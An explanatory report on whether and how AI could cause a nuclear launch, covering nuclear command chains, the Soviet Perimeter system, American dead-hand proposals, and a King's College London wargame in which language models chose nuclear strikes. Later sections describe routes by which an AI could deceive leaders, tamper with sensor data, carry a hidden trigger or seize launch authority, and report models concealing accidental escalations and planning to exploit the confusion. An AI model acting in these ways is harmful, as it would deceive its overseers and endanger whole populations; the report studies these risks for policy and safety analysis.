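# AI and nuclear launch: how an AI could cause an attack, and how to tell it from a malfunction or sabotage

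## What an AI-launched nuclear attack would be, in fiction and in practice

An AI-initiated nuclear launch is one that an AI system sets in motion by its own choice, without a human order. There is no known case, but nuclear-armed states run computers along much of the path from the first sensor reading to the launch order, and US military officials want AI in more of it. People often confuse the question of whether an AI could cause a launch with the question of whether anyone could establish that an AI had caused it, rather than a fault, a mistake or a saboteur.

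Novelists and film-makers imagined AI-launched nuclear attacks decades before such an attack was practical. The most useful difference between their stories is who has the authority to launch.

### Launch authority in the films

*The Invisible Boy* (1957) was arguably the first film to combine AI and nuclear weapons, according to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers. In the film, a laboratory supercomputer plans to conquer the world with a military weapons satellite. Humans hold the authority because the machine lacks a code that only one scientist knows. To get the code, it hypnotises people, implants electronics in them and takes the scientist's son hostage.

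In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones filmed in 1970, the US president by contrast deliberately gives a computer control of the nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union turns out to have a similar machine. When the two governments cut the link between the computers, each fires a missile at the other side's territory, using powers its own government gave it. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a computer network called Skynet has similarly been put in charge of US defences. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet fires at Russia because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

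*WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, so engineers replace them with a computer called WOPR. A teenager breaks into it, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a simulated war that officers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistake for a Soviet attack. For most of the film, people still decide whether to retaliate, but they do so based on false information. The computer tries to find the launch codes itself only at the end.

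According to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. MEL Magazine reports that four days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the most senior officer in the US armed forces, "Could something like this really happen?" New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* says the answer came a week later, and it was that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The Modern War Institute at West Point connects the episode to NSDD-145, the classified 1984 directive on the security of government telecommunications and computer systems. All these accounts rely on one book, Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, so they don't corroborate one another. Reagan was asking about intruders, and the directive's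 title suggests the same concern. Nobody in the room seems to have worried about the film's other idea, that a government might remove the crews and let a computer fire.

The threat in the film *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is a single intercontinental missile, not a rogue machine. The missile appears over the Pacific, less than twenty minutes from Chicago. Satellites failed to detect its launch, which one official thinks could mean a cyberattack on US command systems. Nobody finds out who sent it, and the president alone has to decide how to respond. Some experts found the premise unlikely because a real attack would probably involve many missiles and grow out of a conventional war.

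A commentary in AI Frontiers argues against the whole genre that no leader would give away the most important decision of their life, and that authoritarian leaders would be the least willing. This is a strong argument against *Colossus* and Skynet. It is much weaker against the first half of *WarGames*, where the leaders keep their authority and a computer misinforms them, and it doesn't apply to *A House of Dynamite*. The commentary also argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war.

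### From sensor to missile

The real system is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It consists of the sensors, people, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cites an estimate that the American version includes more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. NC3 has to meet two requirements that are in tension. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control official at the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a weapon must always work when its owner wants it to and must never go off without authority.

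The account below describes the American chain because more of it is public. Other states have different arrangements. In India, a Political Council under the prime minister has charge of nuclear weapons, supported by an executive council. In Pakistan, a National Command Authority, also under the prime minister, has charge of them. AI Frontiers reports that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has operational authority to launch.

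**Sensors.** Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket as it climbs. Ground radars then track the missile in flight, and aircraft with radars can fill gaps. When a reading crosses a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path, software generates an alert with no human involved. According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system triggers an alert only when at least two different, independent sensor systems have detected the threat.

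**Assessment.** Alerts go to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases to assess whether the alert is genuine. Human analysts check the software's interpretation but don't have time to redo the calculations. The term "early warning" usually covers both the satellites and radars that detect a possible attack and the staff who judge whether it is real.

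**Decision.** In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers present the options, and software in the command centres lays out those options and their consequences. Other programs report continuously on which forces are ready. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in a talk that he would like to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also promised that his headquarters had no WOPR (the computer in the film *WarGames*) and never would. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes the talk at length.

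**Order.** Once the president has decided, software composes a coded emergency message that the forces can authenticate. The message travels by several paths in case an enemy has destroyed some of them. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites reach submerged submarines, and E-6B Mercury aircraft can relay orders if ground stations are gone.

**Crew and missile.** In an American missile launch centre, two officers check that the order is genuine and turn their keys together. Submarine and bomber crews have their own procedures, which also require more than one person. A commander can recall a bomber in flight but not a ballistic missile.

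All of this has to fit inside the flight time of the incoming weapon. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast can arrive in half that time or less. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. The leader would have less than the full 30 minutes, because detection and assessment take up the first minutes and sending the order takes up the last. TWZ gives a more cautious estimate of tens of minutes at best and perhaps much less. According to the commentary, boost-glide hypersonic weapons could cut the window to under ten minutes. They fly little faster than ballistic missiles, but they manoeuvre around sensors, so the warning comes later.

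The short window matters most to a state that plans for launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. A state might plan this way because its silo missiles are at fixed locations the enemy knows, and a first strike might destroy them. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, mainly submarines at sea. Launch on warning saves the silo missiles, but it requires acting on sensor data alone, before any explosion confirms the attack, and early-warning systems have given false alarms before.

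### Automation, learning and planning

Software is already used at every one of these steps until the keys turn. Most of the publicly known software is ordinary automation, which follows rules that people wrote in advance, such as raising an alert if a heat signature exceeds a threshold. An engineer can read such a rule, test it, and find the line that went wrong. States can automate a great deal without AI, and the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, dates from the Cold War.

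A system that learns gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody wrote the rule by which it tells a warhead from a decoy. It may do this better than any hand-written rule but still fail on a case unlike its training data, and engineers would have no faulty line of code to find. AI Frontiers points out that there is no real-world training data for nuclear war.

An AI agent goes further by planning and taking actions through software tools over many steps. It may reach its goal by a route that nobody specified. The term "AI-initiated launch" is meaningful mainly for agents. Saying that an agent "chose" to launch means only that it selected that action from those available, and doesn't imply that it is conscious or malicious.

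Suppose a learned classifier mistakes a test flight for an attack, and the president believes it and orders a strike. An AI would be among the causes of that catastrophe, but the launch would not be AI-initiated, because a human ordered it. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the policy, drew a related distinction when he told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" was a garbled version of what the government had in mind. He expects AI throughout warning and detection, but thinks the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

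Outsiders can't easily tell how far learning systems have already entered the chain. TWZ reports that Major General Ty Neuman, a US Air Force planner, wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the decision-maker to the "shooter". A learned system would then route launch orders but not write them. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated. Their evidence is indirect: military statements of intent and two partnerships. In one, OpenAI's models went to US nuclear weapons laboratories for research. In the other, Anthropic worked with the government to evaluate what its model could do in the nuclear domain. Neither partnership, as described, connects a model to a command system. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI in the next version of a naval data link, though they note that its manufacturer doesn't mention AI.

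By contrast, a study that AI Frontiers quotes describes nuclear command as having combined "automation but not autonomy" for several decades. Both views could be right, since AI may be arriving in sensors and planning tools while no system anywhere has the power to fire.

### The possible causes of an apparent attack

When a screen shows a missile, there are seven explanations to consider.

| Cause | What happened | Is a missile in flight? | Who intended a launch? |
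|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Leaders with authority over the weapons ordered it | Yes | Those leaders |
| False alarm | Sensors or staff report an attack that isn't there | No | Nobody |
| Malfunction | Hardware or software failed to do what its designers built it to do | Possibly | Nobody |
| Human error | Someone misread, mistyped or misunderstood something | Possibly | Nobody |
| Unauthorised launch | People without the authority to order a launch carried one out | Yes | Those people |
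| Sabotage | Someone deliberately made a system fail or act wrongly, often so that it looks like a malfunction | Possibly | Perhaps the saboteur, who may have wanted only confusion |
| AI-initiated launch | An AI system set a launch in motion by its own choice of action | Yes | No human |

The terms overlap. "False alarm" describes what is on the screen, while "malfunction", "human error" and "sabotage" describe what put it there, so a single event can fit two terms, and more can apply as it unfolds. In *By Dawn's Early Light*, a 1990 television film, dissident Soviet officials fire a missile at a Soviet city from Turkey, a NATO member, which is an unauthorised launch disguised as a deliberate attack. Soviet automated systems misidentify it as a NATO strike and fire at the United States. The second launch comes from machinery that is working as its builders intended, but on a false premise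 that the dissidents planted.

The hardest case for the rest of this report is a saboteur who corrupts an AI. The simplest method is to feed the AI bad data without altering the AI itself. Neuman concedes that if the input data is corrupt, there is no way to determine whether the output is sound. He gives this as a reason for keeping a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. Human approval only helps if the person has another source to compare. A saboteur could also alter the system so that it behaves normally until some condition arises.

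In either case, the AI might take the last step, but a human would have arranged for it to do so, and "sabotage" better describes the cause. If the saboteur only wanted to blind a warning system, and the AI acted on the false picture by taking a step toward launch that he had not foreseen, then the sabotage and the AI's action are both causes, and an investigator would need to identify both. A person with access might also instruct an AI agent to attempt a launch. The agent would then be that person's instrument, and the result would be an ordinary unauthorised launch.

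Opinions differ on how much AI adds to this danger. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that outside experts worry about adversaries planting fake information in AI-supported decisions, but he sees this as a version of an old cyber problem and thinks it has perhaps had too much attention, given how slowly AI is entering the field. McGuire noted that AI can also help detect fakes. Both points concern false information and don't address a tampered system that gives its operators no sign of anything wrong.

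### What each side can see

Two governments would be trying to work out the cause of a launch, and they would have very different evidence.

The launching state has its own sensor logs, the traffic on its command networks, the software, and the coded order if there was one. Its investigators can also question the crew. If no valid order exists, the leadership can in principle discover that fairly quickly. Finding out why the missile was launched anyway could take much longer, particularly if a machine-learning system was involved or someone had altered the logs.

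The target state's satellites and radars can show where a missile came from, where it is going and roughly when it will land. They cannot show who ordered the launch, or whether anyone did, so a deliberate strike looks the same as one initiated by an AI. The launch point doesn't always identify the sender either, because a submarine can fire from international waters. Many forces and command systems also serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and Saltini and colleagues warn that this makes it hard for an adversary to tell which kind of action it is facing.

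So the target state depends on what the launching state tells it, and the launching state has reasons to hide the truth. In *Colossus*, after the computers exchange missiles, the American government announces that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviet government blames a large meteorite for the ruin of a Siberian town. Neither wants to admit that it has lost control of its weapons. A real government in that position would have to choose between admitting an embarrassing truth and risking that its adversary would take the launch for an act of war.

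In a false alarm, by contrast, the state that believes it is under attack holds the evidence, because the fault lies in its own sensors or people. The supposed attacker knows it has fired nothing and can say so, but a real attacker might say the same. In *A House of Dynamite*, where the missile is real, the Russian foreign minister denies that Russia or China sent it, and the Americans cannot check his claim before the missile reaches Chicago.

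## Routes by which an AI could cause a launch

An AI could bring about a nuclear launch in four ways. A government could give it the authority to fire, or it could take that authority by breaking into command systems or deceiving the people who run them. In either case, the AI could initiate the launch in the strict sense. The AI could also show leaders an attack that isn't happening, or give them bad advice that they follow. In those two cases, a human still gives the order.

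*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the US think tank RAND, looked at most of these routes. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study considered governments deliberately putting AI into the decision chain, AI deceiving humans into using nuclear weapons, and AI taking control without authority. It found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by these means.

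That finding is about extinction, so it doesn't cover smaller attacks, such as a single missile destroying a city. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that if an AI fired all of the 12,000-plus warheads held by nine countries, the war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. He reasoned that humans are too dispersed, that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

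Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: an objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems (such as the means to launch), the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. A single launch requires much less. The AI needn't be able to operate without human support, and if a government has already given it authority to launch, it needn't persuade or deceive anyone. It also needn't have a hostile objective, because a launch could happen by accident, whereas Vermeer wrote that none of the extinction scenarios could.

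The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the study on other grounds, arguing that once humans had lost control, an AI could kill them off with simple technology and would have unlimited time to do it. This argument concerns what happens after a takeover and does not address how hard it would be to cause a launch.

### Perimeter

Delegation can cause a launch only if a government connects warning sensors to launch orders, switches the connection on, and leaves nobody in between who can stop it. A mistaken reading could then trigger a launch as easily as a real attack could.

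The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, date its deployment to the late 1980s. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give the fullest of the short accounts, and the other descriptions fill in the beginning and the end:

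1. **Activation.** The leadership turns the system on in a crisis, when it fears that it may lose the ability to command its forces. Otherwise the system can't act.
2. **Detonation sensors.** Instruments that measure radiation, ground shocks and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. **Contact with the command.** If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a working link to the leadership.
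4. **Duty officers.** If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as killed and passes launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.
5. **Command rockets.** If the launch goes ahead, special missiles transmit authorisation codes to the surviving nuclear forces, which then fire at the United States.

Accounts of Perimeter disagree on several points, most importantly whether there is a person in the bunker. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, as an essay reposted by Reader Supported News is titled there, says the remaining missiles launch once the sensors detect flashes and radioactivity, with no officer involved. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes the system as semiautomated. If there is an officer, the launch decision belongs to a junior person, and the system determines only when he receives it.

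Accounts also differ on the trigger. Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks, describes a system that treats loss of contact by itself as evidence of a strike on the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz's version requires a nuclear explosion first, which makes the system less likely to mistake an ordinary communications failure for an attack.

It is unclear whether Perimeter still works. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander, Viktor Yesin, has described it as improved and functioning. Both men had reason to want the United States to believe this. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

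By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a version with no officer in the bunker and rejected it, though their reasons are less certain. One good reason to keep the officer is that the two automatic checks aren't independent. An accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the links to the leadership at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards they had thought independent. After such an explosion, only the officer could prevent a full retaliation against the wrong country. Lowther and McGiffin write that American leaders were similarly reluctant to hand launch decisions to computers because the consequences of a failure would be so severe.

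Perimeter may also have made war less likely, because leaders who trust that retaliation will happen without them can wait to see whether an alarm is real. On this view, the system let the Soviet leadership ride out a first strike instead of launching on warning.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, both US deterrence specialists, made the case for an American equivalent in August 2019, arguing that the time to respond to an attack was shrinking. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and the missiles that followed cut this to half an hour or less. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. Stealthy cruise missiles flying low, on indirect paths, might destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them. An enemy who thought the president could not respond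 in time might be tempted to strike first.

They considered three other ways out:

- The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before it responded.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, which they called antithetical to American values.
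- It could place its own fast or stealthy weapons near its adversaries' borders, so that they felt the same pressure and agreed to arms control. A single refusal, by China for example, would defeat this.

Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a fitting response from those the president had chosen in advance, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. They also had doubts, because a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can fight repeated nuclear wars to train one. They thought AI might relieve the time pressure only slightly, and they said that which option the country chose was not their main concern.

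Their War on the Rocks follow-up, five years later, was firmer and more specific. In the system it describes, a newly elected president goes through possible first strikes with advisers in peacetime and picks a response to each. In manual mode, the system shows the president whichever of those responses best fits the attack under way. In automatic mode, it matches the attack to a response and authorises that response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so. As safeguards, two physically different kinds of sensor would have to confirm a launch, and several algorithms of different design would have to agree before data moved forward. A human would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

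Lowther and McGiffin maintain that this design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, but that is hard to reconcile with automatic mode. The president would have decided in advance how to respond to a given kind of attack, but software would decide whether such an attack was happening, and a false alarm is an error in that second decision. Requiring several algorithms to agree helps less than it seems to if engineers trained them all on the same data, because they may then make the same errors.

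The Bulletin's writer quickly replied, finding eerie similarities to the Soviet system. A rebuttal in War on the Rocks soon followed, calling an autonomous command system "a recipe for disaster." It said that Lowther and McGiffin had misread current trends, exaggerated the threat and expected too much of future automation.

Their own list of alternatives also includes a good reply to their argument. If enough weapons survive a surprise attack, nobody has to decide within six minutes, and the United States already keeps missiles on submarines at sea. The remaining danger is that an attack would kill the president and cut the links to those submarines. A state could address that danger with sturdier communications and clear rules of succession before turning to a machine.

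The argument is stronger for a state that is less confident its forces would survive an attack. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green expect that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will be the most likely to accept the risks of automation. The discussion on ChinaTalk went further, with the claim that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States doesn't.

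### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten others. A leader's threat to use nuclear weapons over a limited aim is hard to believe when the opponent also has them, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Theorists compare such a crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel will probably win, because only the other driver can then avoid the crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer would be a similar way to show an opponent that the leader can no longer back down.

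Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people would react this way. They asked British participants to imagine that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO's response. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is on.

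Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether Britain should intervene anyway. The table shows how the automated version changed their answers.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person read | One version | One version, with milder wording | Both versions, in random order |
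| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for intervening | Lower | No significant difference | 9 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it wasn't. Those shown the automated threat were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for the later samples because a real system might well include an override.

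The MPs were less willing to intervene against the automated threat, even though they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters because the machine was unprecedented. Each MP also read both versions, which made the contrast obvious and may have affected their answers. The nine-point shift amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs.

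The experiment also assumes that others believe the machine exists and is on, though convincing them may be the hardest part for a real government. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz accept that verification would be extremely difficult, since no state would share the source code, and that a government might bluff to get the benefit without the risk. They think a bluff could still work if the target saw a reasonable chance that it was true. They describe the effects as modest and advise NATO countries against building such systems. Their results show that a leader could have a motive to automate, or to claim to have done so, but are weak evidence that the threat would succeed.

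### Whether any government would delegate

According to a 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, no state will put an AI in charge of its nuclear weapons. Its main argument is the political one that leaders don't give away their most important decision, and it adds several supporting arguments. Such an AI would have to resist adversaries who manipulate its input data, and engineers have found that kind of robustness very hard to achieve. US law and a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents both favour human control. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so a democratic leader who proposed the idea would risk their career.

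The commentary also argues that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear decisions, because they want it for repeatedly finding and hitting moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about what China buys openly, but a government would be unlikely to advertise for a secret launch system.

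The political argument is convincing for a leader who is alive and in touch with the armed forces, but Perimeter was meant for when the leader might be dead. A leader who refuses to share power can still want revenge to be certain after their death, and switching on a dead hand like Perimeter doesn't reduce their power while they can still give orders. Distrust of subordinates can also push an authoritarian ruler towards automation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them.

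Still, the historical record mostly supports the commentary. The one state known to have built such a system appears to have kept an officer in it, and the American proposal has not been carried out. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that cautious government bureaucracies would be slow to adopt machine learning for nuclear operations, though they noted that simpler rule-based automation had been used there for decades. Full delegation looks unlikely in peacetime. It is more plausible in a severe crisis, in a state that expects an enemy to destroy its leadership, but the state would need to have built the system beforehand.

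### A false picture

An AI without launch authority could cause a launch by misleading the people who have it. The false information would have to reach the leader and survive checks against other sources, and the leader would have to be willing to fire before any warhead lands. According to The Sociable's summary, RAND researchers distinguished "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data or signals, from "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an adversary that persuade leaders a strike is necessary.

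The main American safeguard against the hard kind of deception is the requirement for two different types of sensor, since a deceiver would have to fool both in matching ways. The weak point is any software that combines their data. Participants at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) said that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. If a single learned system interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, an error or a tampered model could make the two falsely agree. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, considers how far AI becomes a single point of failure to be one of the main factors in how dangerous it is.

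No comparable rule covers the soft kind, such as deepfakes. The AI Frontiers commentary reports that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. These episodes are evidence that fakes can reach leaders, but only weak evidence that a leader would launch because of one. A leader can easily share an image without involving staff, whereas a launch goes through officers who would ask what the sensors showed. The more realistic danger is that a president who has spent a week watching convincing fakes of enemy preparations may be readier to believe an ambiguous radar track.

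AI could also change how leaders see the nuclear balance over months or years. Experts convened by RAND worried that better AI analysis of sensor data could convince states that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps (Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018). Horowitz and colleagues describe how machine learning could help a rival find mobile missiles or track submarines. Even a government that only believed its rival could do this might put its forces on higher alert or plan to fire earlier, which would make any later false alarm more dangerous.

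### Advice that leaders follow

The same RAND group was concerned that commanders might decide to launch on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed wrong information. This could lead to a launch only if the software is part of the decision process, its advice favours nuclear use, the leader follows that advice, and nobody with better information can object in time. The safeguards are the human advisers and the time they have to check the software's advice. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried more about AI outputs that are meant to support rapid decisions and that nobody can check than about outputs that people can check without time pressure.

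In their follow-up article, Lowther and McGiffin write that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, and that presidents don't take part in the regular exercises. They use this to argue for software that presents the best-fitting option, but it is also a reason to worry about such software. An inexperienced person with only minutes to decide is badly placed to question the software, and people tend to accept a machine's output anyway (automation bias). CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) adds that operators may use AI unskilfully and may lose their own skills as they rely on it. The officers beside the president might then be less able to catch a mistake.

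An AI's advice would rarely have to overrule a leader's judgement to influence a launch decision, because advice helps to form that judgement. The AI Frontiers commentary rejects this route as well, arguing that political leaders have too much confidence in themselves to follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true, but the same commentary describes how leaders under pressure "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and recalls that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its frantic early days and were dropped later. If software drew up the first list of options, it would influence the decision even if the president had never heard of the software. Experiments could show whether current models would tend to favour or oppose nuclear use, and researchers have begun giving them nuclear options in simulated crises.

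The two sides are closer than they seem, because the commentary also concludes that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. That amounts to saying that influence is enough for an AI to cause a launch. The two sides mainly disagree about what to guard. A rule that only a human may order a launch deals with most of the danger if the danger is delegation, but if influence is enough, the human in charge may still be relying on facts and options that both came from a machine. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* takes the broader view and calls for close study of AI's effects on everything connected to nuclear command. The evidence about time pressure seems to support that view.

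### Taking authority by intrusion or deception

An unauthorised AI would face the most obstacles. It would need a goal that a launch would serve, access to systems that can carry orders, a way to produce an order that the forces would accept as genuine, and enough concealment to avoid being shut down first. RAND's researchers thought such an AI would most likely act through computer networks rather than physical equipment, and they set the scenario in a future when nuclear safeguards were weak.

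AI agents have already broken into ordinary companies' computers, but access to a network is not enough to fire a missile. An intruder in the American system would still need to send an order with valid codes and have a crew of more than one person carry it out. The codes are the more important barrier because crews train to carry out valid orders promptly. A second officer helps protect against a rogue colleague but would probably not stop a perfectly forged order. Even a realistic fake video of the president would not contain the codes.

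Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four of the capabilities needed to cause human extinction, perhaps unintentionally, and notes in Scientific American that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive. Deceiving the people who test a model is very different from obtaining launch codes, and there is no public evidence that any AI has come close to obtaining them.

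A state can make this route much easier by automating launch orders. A system like Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would generate valid orders itself, so an intruder would only have to corrupt the system's sensor data and would not need codes or a crew's cooperation. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a hostile state or group could use this weakness to start a war between its enemies, and an AI agent could in principle do the same.

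Where humans keep the authority to launch, an AI's easiest route is probably to persuade the person who can give a valid order. If it could convince a president that an attack was under way, it would not need to forge an order. Later safeguards would not stop the president's order, because crews check whether an order is authentic, not whether the president was right to give it.

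## What language models do when given nuclear options in simulations

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have chosen nuclear strikes in many simulated crises, but how often they do so depends heavily on the simulation's rules and wording. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment that drew the most press attention. At King's College London, Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

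### The King's College London games

Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two countries were fictional but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public statement of intent and an actual move, which didn't have to match the statement. Both sides moved at the same time.

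The models picked their moves from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a number but showed the models only the descriptions. Eight options were concessions, down to complete surrender at −95. Zero meant returning to pre-crisis positions, and 100 was all-out conventional war. The ten nuclear options were numbered above 100.

| Value | Option | Does it include a nuclear strike on the enemy? |
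|---|---|---|
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | No |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | No |
| 250 | Test or detonate a weapon somewhere remote | No |
| 350 | Target the enemy's forces and demand withdrawal | No |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical weapon | Yes |
| 575 | Strike a military base in the enemy's homeland | Yes |
| 725 | Carry out several tactical strikes | Yes |
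| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender | No |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning | No |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Yes |

The study's most quoted figure is that tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons, occurred in 95% of the games (20 out of 21). Payne counted games in which either side reached 450 or higher, which includes threats at 850 and 950 that don't involve firing anything. In one game, Claude justified an 850 move as "staying below actual nuclear use." Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had fired. His totals also include moves that the game itself had pushed up the ladder by accident. The share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be somewhat lower than 95%.

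The figure is also a share of games, not of moves. Of the roughly 650 moves the models made, Payne lists only 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, though others came on the final turns of games.

Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The tournament had only three all-out attacks on cities. Gemini deliberately chose one of them, after a briefing that the enemy was about to strike and that hesitation meant annihilation. The other two happened when accidents raised GPT-5.2's moves from 725 and 950 to 1000. In a game with the same briefing as Gemini's, Claude opened by standing down, reasoning that its intelligence was too uncertain to justify a strike.

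The models mostly explained nuclear use as a means to an end. Claude described a limited strike as a way to show that it would not passively accept conventional defeat and still leave room for de-escalation. GPT-5.2 stressed that its strikes would avoid population centres, whereas Gemini threatened to strike them.

GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Its reasoning before one last-turn strike was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." Payne suspects that human ratings trained GPT-5.2 to show restraint, but that this restraint fails under enough pressure. He acknowledges that an outsider can't prove this, and that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

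Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in Payne's paper that figure covers every move from nuclear signalling upwards. For moves at 450 or above, he gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

### How the models read accidents

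Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three rungs, to simulate a miscommunication, an unauthorised act or a technical failure. The game notified the model of the accident but showed the opponent only the resulting move. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited models to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now think it unpredictable. Models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

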